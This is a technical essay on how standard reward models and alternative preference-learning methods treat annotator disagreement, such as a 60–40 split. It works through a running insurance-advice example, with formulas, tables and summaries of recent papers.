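Here p² is the chance that A wins twice in a row, p³ the chance that it wins three times in a row, and so on. Each extra comparison lets the researcher estimate one more term. The table shows how much of the gap, on average, an estimate based on this sum recovers.

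| How often the person chooses A | True gap in log odds | One comparison | Two comparisons | Five comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 2.22 |

Five comparisons recover nearly all the strength of a mild preference but less than half that of a very strong one. Too few repeats can therefore hide that a minority cares much more than the majority.

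Aiyer and Shao limit how strong preferences can be, so the missing part shrinks quickly with each repeat. They prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. Making the gap ten times smaller adds a roughly constant number of repeats, and no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method estimates each person's gap, caps it at its largest possible value and averages the results. It can need a hundred times as many repeats when the gap is ten times smaller, because the cap stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out.

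They also describe a method that chooses the number of repeats at random for each user and task. Most users answer only once or twice, and the few longer series get extra weight. In simulations with utility gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002 on a zero-to-one scale, the method averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task. Small gaps still require many people, since by their formula a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many combinations of user and task.

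These results depend on independent repeats and a known noise scale that is the same for everyone. A person who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it would appear to have a much stronger preference than they do. The experiments used simulated answers, although some of the preferences behind them came from real votes on Chatbot Arena. Existing data rarely contain these repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

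### A low-cost protocol

Two measurements are enough to distinguish the three insurance groups: retest agreement identifies the divided group, and the small-improvement test separates the other two.

An AI company could begin with data it already has, such as response times and how the split varies between groups of annotators. It could then ask 500 people to each repeat one comparison they had already made, using pairs that split about 60 to 40. If 68 percent made the same choice both times, stable differences between people would probably account for 25 to 42 percent of the variance in choices. The company could use the more expensive measurements only on pairs where the cause of the split would affect what it does.

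| Measurement | Readings it separates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the shares in different groups of annotators | Shows a minimum amount of population heterogeneity | Stable differences within each group |
| Record response times, starting after people have read both responses | Close calls from larger gaps, if the pairs are equally easy to understand | Whose answers vary; whether people skimmed |
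| Repeat the pair days later, in the opposite order | Individual inconsistency from population heterogeneity | The size of the gap; memory and changes of mind |
| Improve one response slightly and ask again | Close calls from larger gaps | Whether people with larger gaps are inconsistent or divided; improvements nobody notices |
| Ask how confident people are and how much the choice matters | Close calls from important choices that are hard to judge | Differences in how people use the scale; consequences they don't know about |
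| Offer "equally good" and "I can't tell" as separate answers | Equal value from indecisiveness or difficulty in judging | People who choose either answer to save time |
| Ask for a favourite among three responses | Different mixtures of annotator types that give the same pairwise shares | Whether a type belongs to a person or only to that occasion |

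## What does a standard reward model do with sixty percent?

To train a reward model, engineers minimize a loss, which measures how badly the model's scores predict annotators' choices. For one comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ converts a difference in score into a probability. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the response the annotator chose.

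Suppose sixty of a hundred annotators choose A over B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The average loss is:

L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

During training, each label for A pushes d up by 1 − σ(d), and each label for B pushes it down by σ(d). With sixty labels for A and forty for B, these pushes balance when σ(d) is 0.6, because sixty upward pushes of 0.4 equal forty downward pushes of 0.6. The best d is therefore log 1.5, or about 0.405, which gives an average loss of 0.673. The loss would be 0.693 if the model scored A and B equally, and 1.249 if it scored A higher by 3.

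The formula uses only the number of annotators who chose each response, so the healthy adults, the divided group and the people near the break-even point all train the model towards the same 0.405. A 60–40 pair also has little influence on the model. Fitting it correctly, rather than scoring the responses equally, lowers the average loss by 0.02, compared with 0.49 for a pair that splits 95 to 5.

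### One label per pair

Most pairs in a training set have only one label. If that label is for A, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so a model that could score every response separately would increase d without limit. In practice the model uses the same parameters for all responses, so it has to infer the split from similar pairs. If annotators chose the cheaper plan in 600 of 1,000 comparisons of insurance advice, a model that can't tell those comparisons apart will predict 60 percent for each. It would do this even if annotators all agreed on every comparison, with the cheaper plan better in 600 cases and worse in 400.

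The prediction may also reflect a lack of data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a penalty for large scores to the loss so that a best fit always exists. Suppose the penalty is half the square of d, added to the total loss for the pair:

| Labels for the pair | Best d | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for A | 0.40 | 60% |
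| 60 for A, 40 for B | 0.39 | 60% |
| 100 for A | 3.36 | 97% |

A standard reward model can predict sixty percent from a single label or from a hundred divided ones. More data could easily move the first prediction to 97 percent but would hardly change the second. *RewardUQ* explains that the standard model treats the reward as a fixed number and attributes all the randomness in people's answers to the label, so any uncertainty about the reward itself comes from having too little data.

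Labels can also lose information before training starts. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that preferences of 51 percent and 99 percent can end up as the same label. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice. A 60–40 pair then looks unanimous, and the best d is no longer 0.405. The loss formula would accept a fraction such as 0.6 instead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes such fractions from four public datasets with several annotations per pair, and compares training on them with training on the majority's choice.

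### The limit on accuracy

Developers often judge a reward model by how many new labels it predicts correctly. Because the model gives each response one score, it always predicts the same winner for a given pair. It will be right 60 percent of the time on average if it predicts A, and 40 percent if it predicts B. A model that randomly predicted A 60 percent of the time and B otherwise would be right only 52 percent of the time. A model that always predicts A can still score above the 60 percent limit on a small test, since ten new labels will include seven or more for A about 38 percent of the time.

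If annotators split 60–40 on half the pairs in a test set and 90–10 on the other half, the best possible accuracy is 75 percent. The 67 percent that Eldagla and colleagues measured on Community Alignment could therefore be close to the limit or well below it, and we can't tell which without repeated labels on the same pairs.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap. A model with a d of 0.01 and one with a d of 10 are both right 60 percent of the time, but a policy trained on the second would almost never produce B.

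### How pooling ranks three responses

Pooling hides how strong people's preferences are, and with three or more responses it can also reverse a majority preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that with unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a separate score for every response, training ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average probability that people prefer a response to each of the others, and is named after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

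Halpern and colleagues give a short proof based on the same balance of pushes. At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each response's score cancel, so the model's predicted average win rate for that response equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

Suppose we add a third insurance response, C, which recommends the same plan as B but explains it slightly less well. Sixty people rank the responses in the order A, B, C, and forty rank them in the order B, C, A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern in a five-person example about favourite colours.

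| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B's average win rate is 70 percent, A's is 60 and C's is 20. The model therefore scores B above A, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B. If each person in that 60 percent gains $1,000 from A's plan and everyone else loses $1,000, A is also better on average, so the model's ranking contradicts both the majority preference and the average outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when, in every pair, the majority favours the option with the higher average utility.

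Forty people put A last, and nobody puts B last. But those forty put A last only because C repeats B's advice, so A's position doesn't show how much they dislike it. This weakens one possible defence of the ranking, that Borda count favours responses that few people put last.

The result also depends on which responses the developer samples. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A gets the highest score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses a survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car to estimate how much each political group valued the four possible answers, then calculates the Borda counts. There too, shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed which one came first. If developers train on majority labels instead, the model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which would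 put A first.

The "voters" can also be questions or instructions. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) treats each question as a voter and constructs an example in which the strategy with the highest total utility is not the best one for any question, and Borda count does not select it. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7 percent of the time, while one trained on both kinds of label preferred it 25.1 percent of the time.

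Real reward models can rank options differently from Borda count because the scores they assign to different options are not independent. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with too few adjustable features can even reverse a unanimous preference, because getting that pair wrong lets it fit other pairs better.

### When pooled data still fit

Pooling can still put options in the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, the learned order matches the order of average utilities if the variation around each option's average is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The errors of a group of similar people could meet this condition, and stable differences in taste could happen to meet it too.

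A Bradley–Terry model can rank responses correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. With only two responses, it can fit any share, but with three, the odds of choosing the first over the third must equal the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third. In the earlier population, 60 percent of people like long responses and 40 percent dislike them, and each person's choices fit the model exactly. The population as a whole chooses long over medium 59 percent of the time, and medium over short 59 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry would therefore require it to choose long over short about 68 percent of the time, but the actual share is 60 percent.

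*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition. The data fit the model if every response can be assigned a positive number such that, for any pair A and B, A's wins divided by B's wins equals A's number divided by B's. When no such numbers exist, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the actual shares of wins, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The scores then depend on the mix of sampled responses, even with unlimited data.

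Pukdee and colleagues also show that data will always fit the standard reward model if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. A developer might take preferred responses from a strong AI model and rejected ones from a weak model. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the strong model produces it and how often the weak one does. If the strong model produces A one and a half times as often as the weak one, and both produce B equally often, the reward model will predict a 60 percent preference for A even though no one has compared the two responses. A good fit may therefore reflect how the developer built the pairs rather than what people prefer.

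### Sixty people gain 1 and forty lose 5

Suppose that sixty people would each gain 1 from getting A instead of B, and forty would each lose 5. If everyone gets A, the group gains 60 and loses 200, an average loss of 1.4 per person. But if everyone chooses the response that is better for them, 60 percent of the labels favor A, and the reward model scores A 0.405 higher than B. With the weak penalty from the insurance example at the start, the trained policy would produce A about 98 percent of the time.

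The model can do better if people make mistakes. The table assumes that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula and varies how many log-odds units a gain of 1 is worth.

| Log odds per unit of gain | The sixty choose A | The forty choose A | Pooled share for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 88% | Almost never | 53% | 0.11 |
| 10 | Almost always | Almost never | 60% | 0.41 |

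In the first row, the sixty often choose B because they have little to lose, while the forty almost never choose A. This difference in consistency partly reflects how much people care, and it leads the model to correctly rank B above A. As people choose more reliably, that information disappears. Once the sixty choose A more than about 83 percent of the time, the model favours A, even though it is worse on average.

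Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a similar case in which 70 percent of people gain 1 from an option and the rest lose 3 or more. If each unit of gain adds one to the log-odds of choosing the option, standard training favours that option however large the minority's loss. They also show that, for scores based on normally distributed features, standard training learns a weighted average of people's utilities, with less weight for people whose choices vary less. Someone who splits 95–5 on a typical pair has a choice variance of 0.0475, about a fifth that of someone who splits 60–40.

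Aouad and colleagues prove that a majority does favour the response with the higher average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In this group, the forty large losses break that symmetry. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns not to mention a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and find the information slightly annoying. They also warn that a system that gives extreme preferences their full weight could serve a small group whose preferences are dangerous.

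### How much value can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the largest possible loss of this kind. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could provide, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible. They assume that:

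- each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1;
- each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same noise scale, where β is the log odds of choosing a response worth 1 over a response worth 0;
- the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the policy can treat each prompt separately.

If people pick the worthless response over the perfect one once in a hundred times, β is about 4.6.

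| Training method | Worst-case distortion | When β is 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | Equal to that minimum | 2.34 |
| Standard training, with no limit on how far the policy can move | At most the square of that minimum | At most 5.5 |
| Standard training, with a limit | Can grow exponentially with β | No comparable guarantee |

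Nash learning therefore guarantees at least 43 percent of the best possible average utility, and standard training without a limit guarantees at least 18 percent. Some loss is unavoidable because choice probabilities rise steeply when the gap in value is small and level off as it grows. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response, and everyone else gets a tiny utility from all the others. They choose the group sizes so that choices between any two responses split evenly, which means no method can tell which response is special.

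Nash learning uses no scores and looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of all comparisons with those of any other permitted policy. When 60 percent prefer A to B and nothing limits the policy, it always produces A. It does the same in the three-response insurance example, where the standard model ranks B first. If the three preferences form a cycle of 60 percent each, it produces each response a third of the time.

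So Nash learning does not protect the forty people who lose 5. On the scale from 0 to 1, suppose the sixty value A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the forty value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B, so a policy that always gives A provides less than a third of the utility of always giving B. Nash learning produces this policy once β exceeds about 8, where people choose the worst response over the best less than once in 3,000 times.

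The ratio depends on where zero is set. If the sixty instead value A at 1 and B at 0.8, each person's gap between A and B stays the same, and so do their choices. Giving everyone A still yields 0.28 less utility on average than giving everyone B. But the ratio falls from 3.3 to about 1.5, so a larger distortion does not necessarily mean a larger loss.

The exponential result for standard training holds only under unusual conditions. People must constantly compare A and B with a third response that the policy can hardly ever produce, which distorts the scores of the two it can produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared responses come from the starting model. They show that it can be unlimited if the developer does not sample the two responses in a pair independently.

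Losses in practice may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, and a method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

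### Labels from an AI judge

Developers also use AI models to label comparisons. If one AI judge compares A and B a hundred times and chooses A sixty times, the reward model again learns a gap of 0.405. But those labels measure only how much that judge's choices vary, not how people differ. In the divided insurance group, a judge that predicts most users are healthy might choose A every time, even though forty people in a hundred are better off with B.

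The developer can change the judge's split, even when what people want stays the same, by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random an AI model's output is. If the judge answers with a single letter, A or B, and picks A 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares the odds and raises A's share to 69 percent. At a temperature of zero, the judge always picks A.

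*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests asking the judge for a confidence score and using it as a fractional label. A confidence of 60 percent that A is better is different from a prediction that 60 percent of people would choose A. A developer could ask the judge for that prediction instead, but would need real people's answers to check its accuracy.

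## How should reward modelling change under each reading?

Standard training produces the same reward gap of 0.405 for all three insurance groups. A developer who knows why a pair split 60–40 can do better by changing the labels, the formula or the kind of output the reward model gives. Most of these changes need data that ordinary preference datasets lack, and each can do harm if the developer has misjudged the cause of the split.

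### When individuals are inconsistent

If A is better for everyone and each person picks it with probability 0.6, the votes for B are mistakes, and collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be right. The majority picks A 68 percent of the time with five labels and 98 percent with 101.

With several labels per pair, a developer can train on the majority's choice or on the share of annotators who preferred each response, which is called a soft label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares the two using MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotations per comparison. On a benchmark of human votes, a small model trained on soft labels was right 59.3 percent of the time, against 57.1 percent for one trained on majority labels. The average squared error of the soft-label model's probabilities was 0.236, against 0.295 for the majority-label model. Always predicting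 50 percent would score 0.25, so the majority-label model was overconfident enough to do worse than that. But on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is supposed to be clearly better, majority labels gave higher accuracy, 75.9 percent against 71.7.

Developers can also allow for some annotators being more reliable than others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways of adding this to the Bradley–Terry model. If d is A's score minus B's, the probability that a particular annotator chooses A is one of these:

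q·σ(d) + (1 − q)·σ(−d)

σ(α·d)

In the first formula, q is the chance that the annotator records the answer the shared scores would produce. Someone with a q of 0.9 misclicks on a tenth of all pairs, however obvious they are. In the second formula, α multiplies the gap between the scores, so an annotator with a low α struggles with close pairs but still gets obvious ones right. On a pair that a typical annotator would get right 99 percent of the time, an annotator with a q of 0.9 is right 89 percent of the time, and one with an α of 0.5 is right 91 percent of the time. On a 60–40 pair, the figures are 58 and 55 percent.

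Both formulas need annotator identities and many labels per annotator. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the rewards and the annotators' scales together. It fixes part of the scale in advance because different combinations of rewards and scales would otherwise fit the data equally well.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability without knowing any correct answers. Their method starts with a guess about each annotator, uses it to infer the true preference for every pair, and then re-estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they match the inferred preferences. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Suppose that one annotator who is right 90 percent of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60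 percent of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better and ties are impossible, the probability that A is better is:

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

The reliable annotator therefore outweighs the other two. Huang and colleagues also give each pair a training weight that rises with agreement among annotators, and reliable annotators count more toward that agreement. With their weighting constant set to one, a 60–40 pair gets a little over half the weight of a unanimous pair.

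With Llama 3 8B and MultiPref, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. With Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. The method also helped on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list in place of an annotator's identity, so it is hard to attribute those gains to knowing which annotators are reliable.

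The method assumes that each pair has one true preference. That fits the healthy adults, but in the divided group it would make the forty people with a chronic illness look like poor annotators. A model with a signed α could even give them negative values, so that every vote they cast for B would count as evidence for A.

### A noise scale for each prompt

People may also be inconsistent because a particular task is hard to judge. Khorasani and colleagues allow for this in a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO treats the following quantity as the score of a response y:

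β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. Making A more probable relative to the starting model therefore raises A's score.

Their method, uncertainty-normalized margin DPO, has four steps:

1. Turn each comparison's overall strength rating, k, into a margin. For the weakest rating, the preferred response should lead by one point, and for the strongest, by three.
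2. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups, with these margins and no noise scale.
3. Use each auxiliary policy to score the group it did not train on, and fit a small network that predicts a noise scale, q, from features of the prompt. Leads that fall short of their margins favour a larger q, and leads that exceed them favour a smaller one. The scale must stay between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of one.
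4. Freeze the scale and train the final policy.

The final loss is −log σ(d/q − k) in the first version and −log σ((d − k)/q) in the second, where d is the preferred response's lead, k is the margin and q is the noise scale. Suppose k and q are both 2. In the first version, the preferred response must lead by more than 4 to clear the margin, because the margin is measured in units of noise. In the second, it must still lead by more than 2, but the gradient around that point is half as large as on an ordinary prompt, where q is 1.

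The most successful variant uses the second loss and divides each response's log probability ratio by its length. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions.

| Training method | Wins against DPO on HelpSteer3 | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 16.4% |
| Margins, constant scale | 54.8% | – |
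| Margins, learned scale | 55.8% | – |
| Margins and length normalization, constant scale | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margins and length normalization, learned scale | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The learned scale added about nine points on HelpSteer3 with length normalization but only one without it. The version without length normalization, however, used a scale fitted with a smaller model. On the same prompts, the length-normalized policy with a learned scale beat the one with a constant scale 57.7 percent of the time.

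Models rather than people judged these results. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, judged the HelpSteer3 responses, and GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval responses by comparing them with GPT-4 Turbo's. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't show whether a policy serves the people whose preferences were in the minority.

Khorasani and colleagues state that the fitted scale need not equal the noise in people's annotations because it can also reflect errors in the auxiliary policies. They prove that differences in how much response lengths vary can alone produce different scales. Their main training data did not include individual annotators' judgments, so the network had no information about whether annotators agreed with each other or were individually consistent. Most prompts had only one pair of responses, and only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts had comparisons whose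 margins could, even in theory, determine the scale for that prompt.

A large q is wrong for a prompt that is contentious but not confusing. The annotators know what they want, and the policy would learn less from their answers because they want different things.

### When people have different preferences

A mixture model replaces the single reward function with several, one for each type of person:

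P(A over B) = Σₖ wₖ · σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

Here rₖ is the reward function for type k and wₖ is the proportion of people of that type. *MiCRo* (2025) lets the proportions depend on the prompt, since the people who ask about insurance for chronic illness will differ from those who ask about student cover.

To see how training separates the types, suppose that ninety people each compare low-premium and high-premium advice five times. Sixty choose the low premium four times and thirty choose it once, so 60 percent of all choices favour the low premium. Training a two-type model might start from the assumption that half the people belong to each type, with a log-odds gap of +1 in type 1 and −1 in type 2.

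The first step estimates the probability that each person belongs to each type. For someone who chose the low premium four times and the high premium once, the odds of being type 1 are e³, or about 20 to one, which is a probability of 95.3 percent. For someone who did the reverse, the probability is 4.7 percent. The second step updates the proportions and gaps. Type 1 now contains 60 × 0.953 + 30 × 0.047 = 58.6 people, or 65 percent of the total. Weighted by those probabilities, 78.5 percent of type 1's choices are for the low premium, so its gap becomes log(0.785/0.215), or 1.30.

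| | People in type 1 | Gap in type 1 | Gap in type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| After one update | 65% | +1.30 | −1.08 |
| After many updates | 67% | +1.32 | −1.32 |

If the same 450 choices had come from 450 anonymous people, the only usable data would have been the 60 percent figure, and many different mixtures would have fitted it equally well. Aouad and colleagues describe a simpler version of the calculation that assigns each user to a single type and repeats until nobody changes type. They then estimate the average preference by averaging the types' reward functions, weighting each type by its number of users.

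*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding any set of reward functions whose weighted votes match the annotators' votes. The method doesn't need annotator identities because it doesn't try to find the true types. If annotators prefer A to B by 60–40, functions with a total weight of 0.6 should score A higher, and the rest should score B higher. Estimating this split requires several labels per pair. The reward functions are trained one at a time, each on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to reproduce.

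Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect match is computationally hard even for a single prompt, but that an average squared error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε functions. In their experiments, small sets had a lower error than the best possible single function. That standard is easy to beat because the researchers treat a single function as predicting that everyone prefers the response it scores higher. On a 60–40 pair, its squared error is therefore at least 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 60 percent exactly. The advantage of several functions is that each can be used to train its own policy, so a policy can also reflect the minority's preference.

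### A distribution of scores

A reward model can also give each response a range of scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* does this using Thurstone's model with uncorrelated impressions, which gives each response an average score and a standard deviation. Comparisons alone don't determine the size of either, so the method adds two labels per response that record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

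Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, that 90 percent of people would put response A above the low threshold, and that 30 percent would put it above the high one. The corresponding normal scores are 1.28 and −0.52. A's standard deviation is 1 divided by the distance between those scores, or 0.55, and its average is 1.28 standard deviations above 0, or 0.71. If 70 percent put response B above the low threshold and 50 percent above the high one, B's average is 1.00 and its standard deviation is 1.91. B has the higher average, but people differ much more about it.

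In the experiments, these extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, they raised RewardBench accuracy on MultiPref from 71.7 to 80.4 percent, but accuracy on human votes fell from 59.3 to 58.2 percent. The model may have improved on RewardBench by learning how the AI judge rates each response, but those ratings contain little information about how much people differ.

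A single average and standard deviation also describe the divided insurance group badly. The average advantage of A's plan is $200 and the standard deviation is $980, so a normal curve would put the most people near $200, where there is nobody. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a model that learns distributions that can have several peaks. On datasets with several ratings or votes per item, the model predicted multiple peaks more often for items on which annotators disagreed strongly. The ratings for those items were often clustered, although a handful of ratings on a coarse scale can look clustered by chance.

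Even a perfect distribution of scores for each response leaves out whether the same people like both. Suppose A is worth 1 to sixty people and 0 to forty, and B is worth 0 to the sixty and 1 to the forty. If a developer draws the two scores independently, A wins 36 percent of the time, B wins 16 percent and they tie 48 percent, even though none of the hundred people is indifferent.

### Scores for each person

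Personal reward models estimate each person's preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, in which everyone shares a few basic reward functions and each person has their own weights for combining them. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a similar model. This approach requires knowing who made each choice and having a fair number of choices from each person. Gains from personal terms on real data have mostly been small, as in the tests on PRISM and Community Alignment.

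Ignoring real differences can also do damage. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked two small language models during DPO training on conflicting preferences. The preferred response's lead over the rejected one grew for majority labels, but for minority labels it stayed negative and kept falling. This is unavoidable with one score per response when both groups judge the same pair. If the majority prefers A and the minority prefers B, any increase in A's lead over B reduces B's lead over A by the same amount.

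If people are only inconsistent, though, models of different preferences will treat mistakes as preferences. Among a hundred healthy adults who each judged five such pairs, with a 60 percent chance of getting each right, about nine would choose the worse plan at least four times. The first update in the worked example would place those nine almost entirely in type 2. With enough data the two types would merge, but a personal model with only five choices per user could keep recommending a plan that costs the user $1,000 a year. The method of Halpern and colleagues has this problem even with unlimited data, because it must give 40 percent of the weight to functions that prefer the worse plan.

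### When the options are close in value

For a close call, the reward model should learn that the two scores are nearly equal. The most direct evidence of a close call is an annotator labelling the pair a tie. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie label pulls the two scores together exactly as hard as one vote for each response would in total. If response A's score is one point higher than B's, and equally good responses tie half the time, the pull from a tie is 0.37, compared with 0.23 from a single soft label of 50 percent in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand emotions, estimates the tie threshold together with the scores and each annotator's reliability.

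Developers often throw away the evidence that ties provide. Khorasani and colleagues removed ties before training, which reduced HelpSteer3 from 38,459 records to 36,299 and HelpSteer2 from 8,677 to 6,766.

Strength ratings are another source of information, but adding them as margins can have the wrong effect. Suppose sixty annotators call A slightly better, forty call B slightly better, and each rating carries a margin of one. The learned gap is then 0.73, compared with 0.405 without margins, so the model treats a probable close call as a clearer win for A. If the forty instead call B much better, with a margin of three, the gap still favours A by 0.40. No single label can push the scores by more than one unit, however large its margin, so the forty strong objections can't outweigh the sixty mild preferences.

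Khorasani and colleagues found that strength ratings are informative. They set aside one annotator, took the pairs on which all the others preferred the same response, and checked whether that annotator preferred it too. The annotator agreed 96.4 percent of the time when the others' average rating was weak, and every time when it was moderate or strong. They point out that a strong rating may mean that the difference in value is large, or that it is large only relative to the noise.

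### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals of preference strength, such as response time, without assigning strength a number. It assumes only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, the signal ranks stronger preferences above weaker ones. For response times, the group might be all comparisons by one annotator, since ten seconds may mean something different for a fast reader than for a slow one.

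The method sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a score of zero at the end. It then applies Luce's rule to the gaps, so the comparison with the largest gap is the most likely to come first, and repeats the rule on the rest. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed order as probable as possible.

For example, suppose an annotator strongly preferred one response in pair 1 and slightly preferred one in pair 2. If the reward model gives them gaps of 2 and 0.405, the probability of the observed order is:

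e² / (e² + e^0.405 + 1) × e^0.405 / (e^0.405 + 1) = 0.747 × 0.6 = 0.45

If the model ranked the two gaps in the wrong order, the probability would be only 0.13. The item with a score of zero keeps the gaps positive, because every preferred response should score higher than the rejected one. When a group has only one comparison, the calculation is identical to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without strength information.

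On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of preference strength. Using agreement between the four annotators improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, and ResponseRank reached the ordinary model's final accuracy with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators were also filling in reasons and other ratings.

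Agreement was the only signal that clearly worked on real data, but it is also the signal that can't separate the readings of 60 percent. ResponseRank would put both the divided insurance group's pair and the healthy adults' pair near the bottom, along with pairs whose options are almost equal, even though each person in the divided group has $1,000 at stake. If the developer then treats the resulting small gaps as evidence that the choice hardly matters, the policy may choose between the two plans based on how well they are written.

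### Discarding contested pairs

Many developers remove pairs on which annotators disagree, or give them less weight. A developer who kept only the pairs on which at least three quarters of annotators agree would drop all three insurance pairs.

For the healthy adults, filtering out this comparison removes forty mistakes but also sixty correct answers, so the reward model has to infer the value of a $1,000 saving from easier pairs. Collecting more labels would be better. In the divided group, the filter removes the evidence that forty people need B. For the people near the break-even point, it removes the evidence that the plans are nearly equal. If the remaining data mostly favour low premiums, the model may score A far above B.

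Huang and colleagues' method discards pairs that it classifies as ties, which they see as removing noise. It classified 29 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 32 percent in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12 percent in each when every annotator counted equally. Just dropping the pairs that annotators felt least confident about raised Llama 3's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7 to 45.2 percent, about half the gain from the full method. But higher scores from an AI judge don't show that the discarded labels were wrong.

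*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) similarly treats minority labels as harmful when training image generators, and reduces their influence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the model that judged the HelpSteer3 results, goes further by reversing some labels. It keeps a pair when two reward models agree with the label and flips the label when they disagree with it. People who checked the results agreed with 86 percent of the kept labels and 92 percent of the flipped ones. This is good evidence that most flipped labels were errors, because checkers would agree with only about 60 percent of flips on pairs that split 60–40. But a fifth of the flipped pairs could still have split 60–40 if people were unanimous on the rest.

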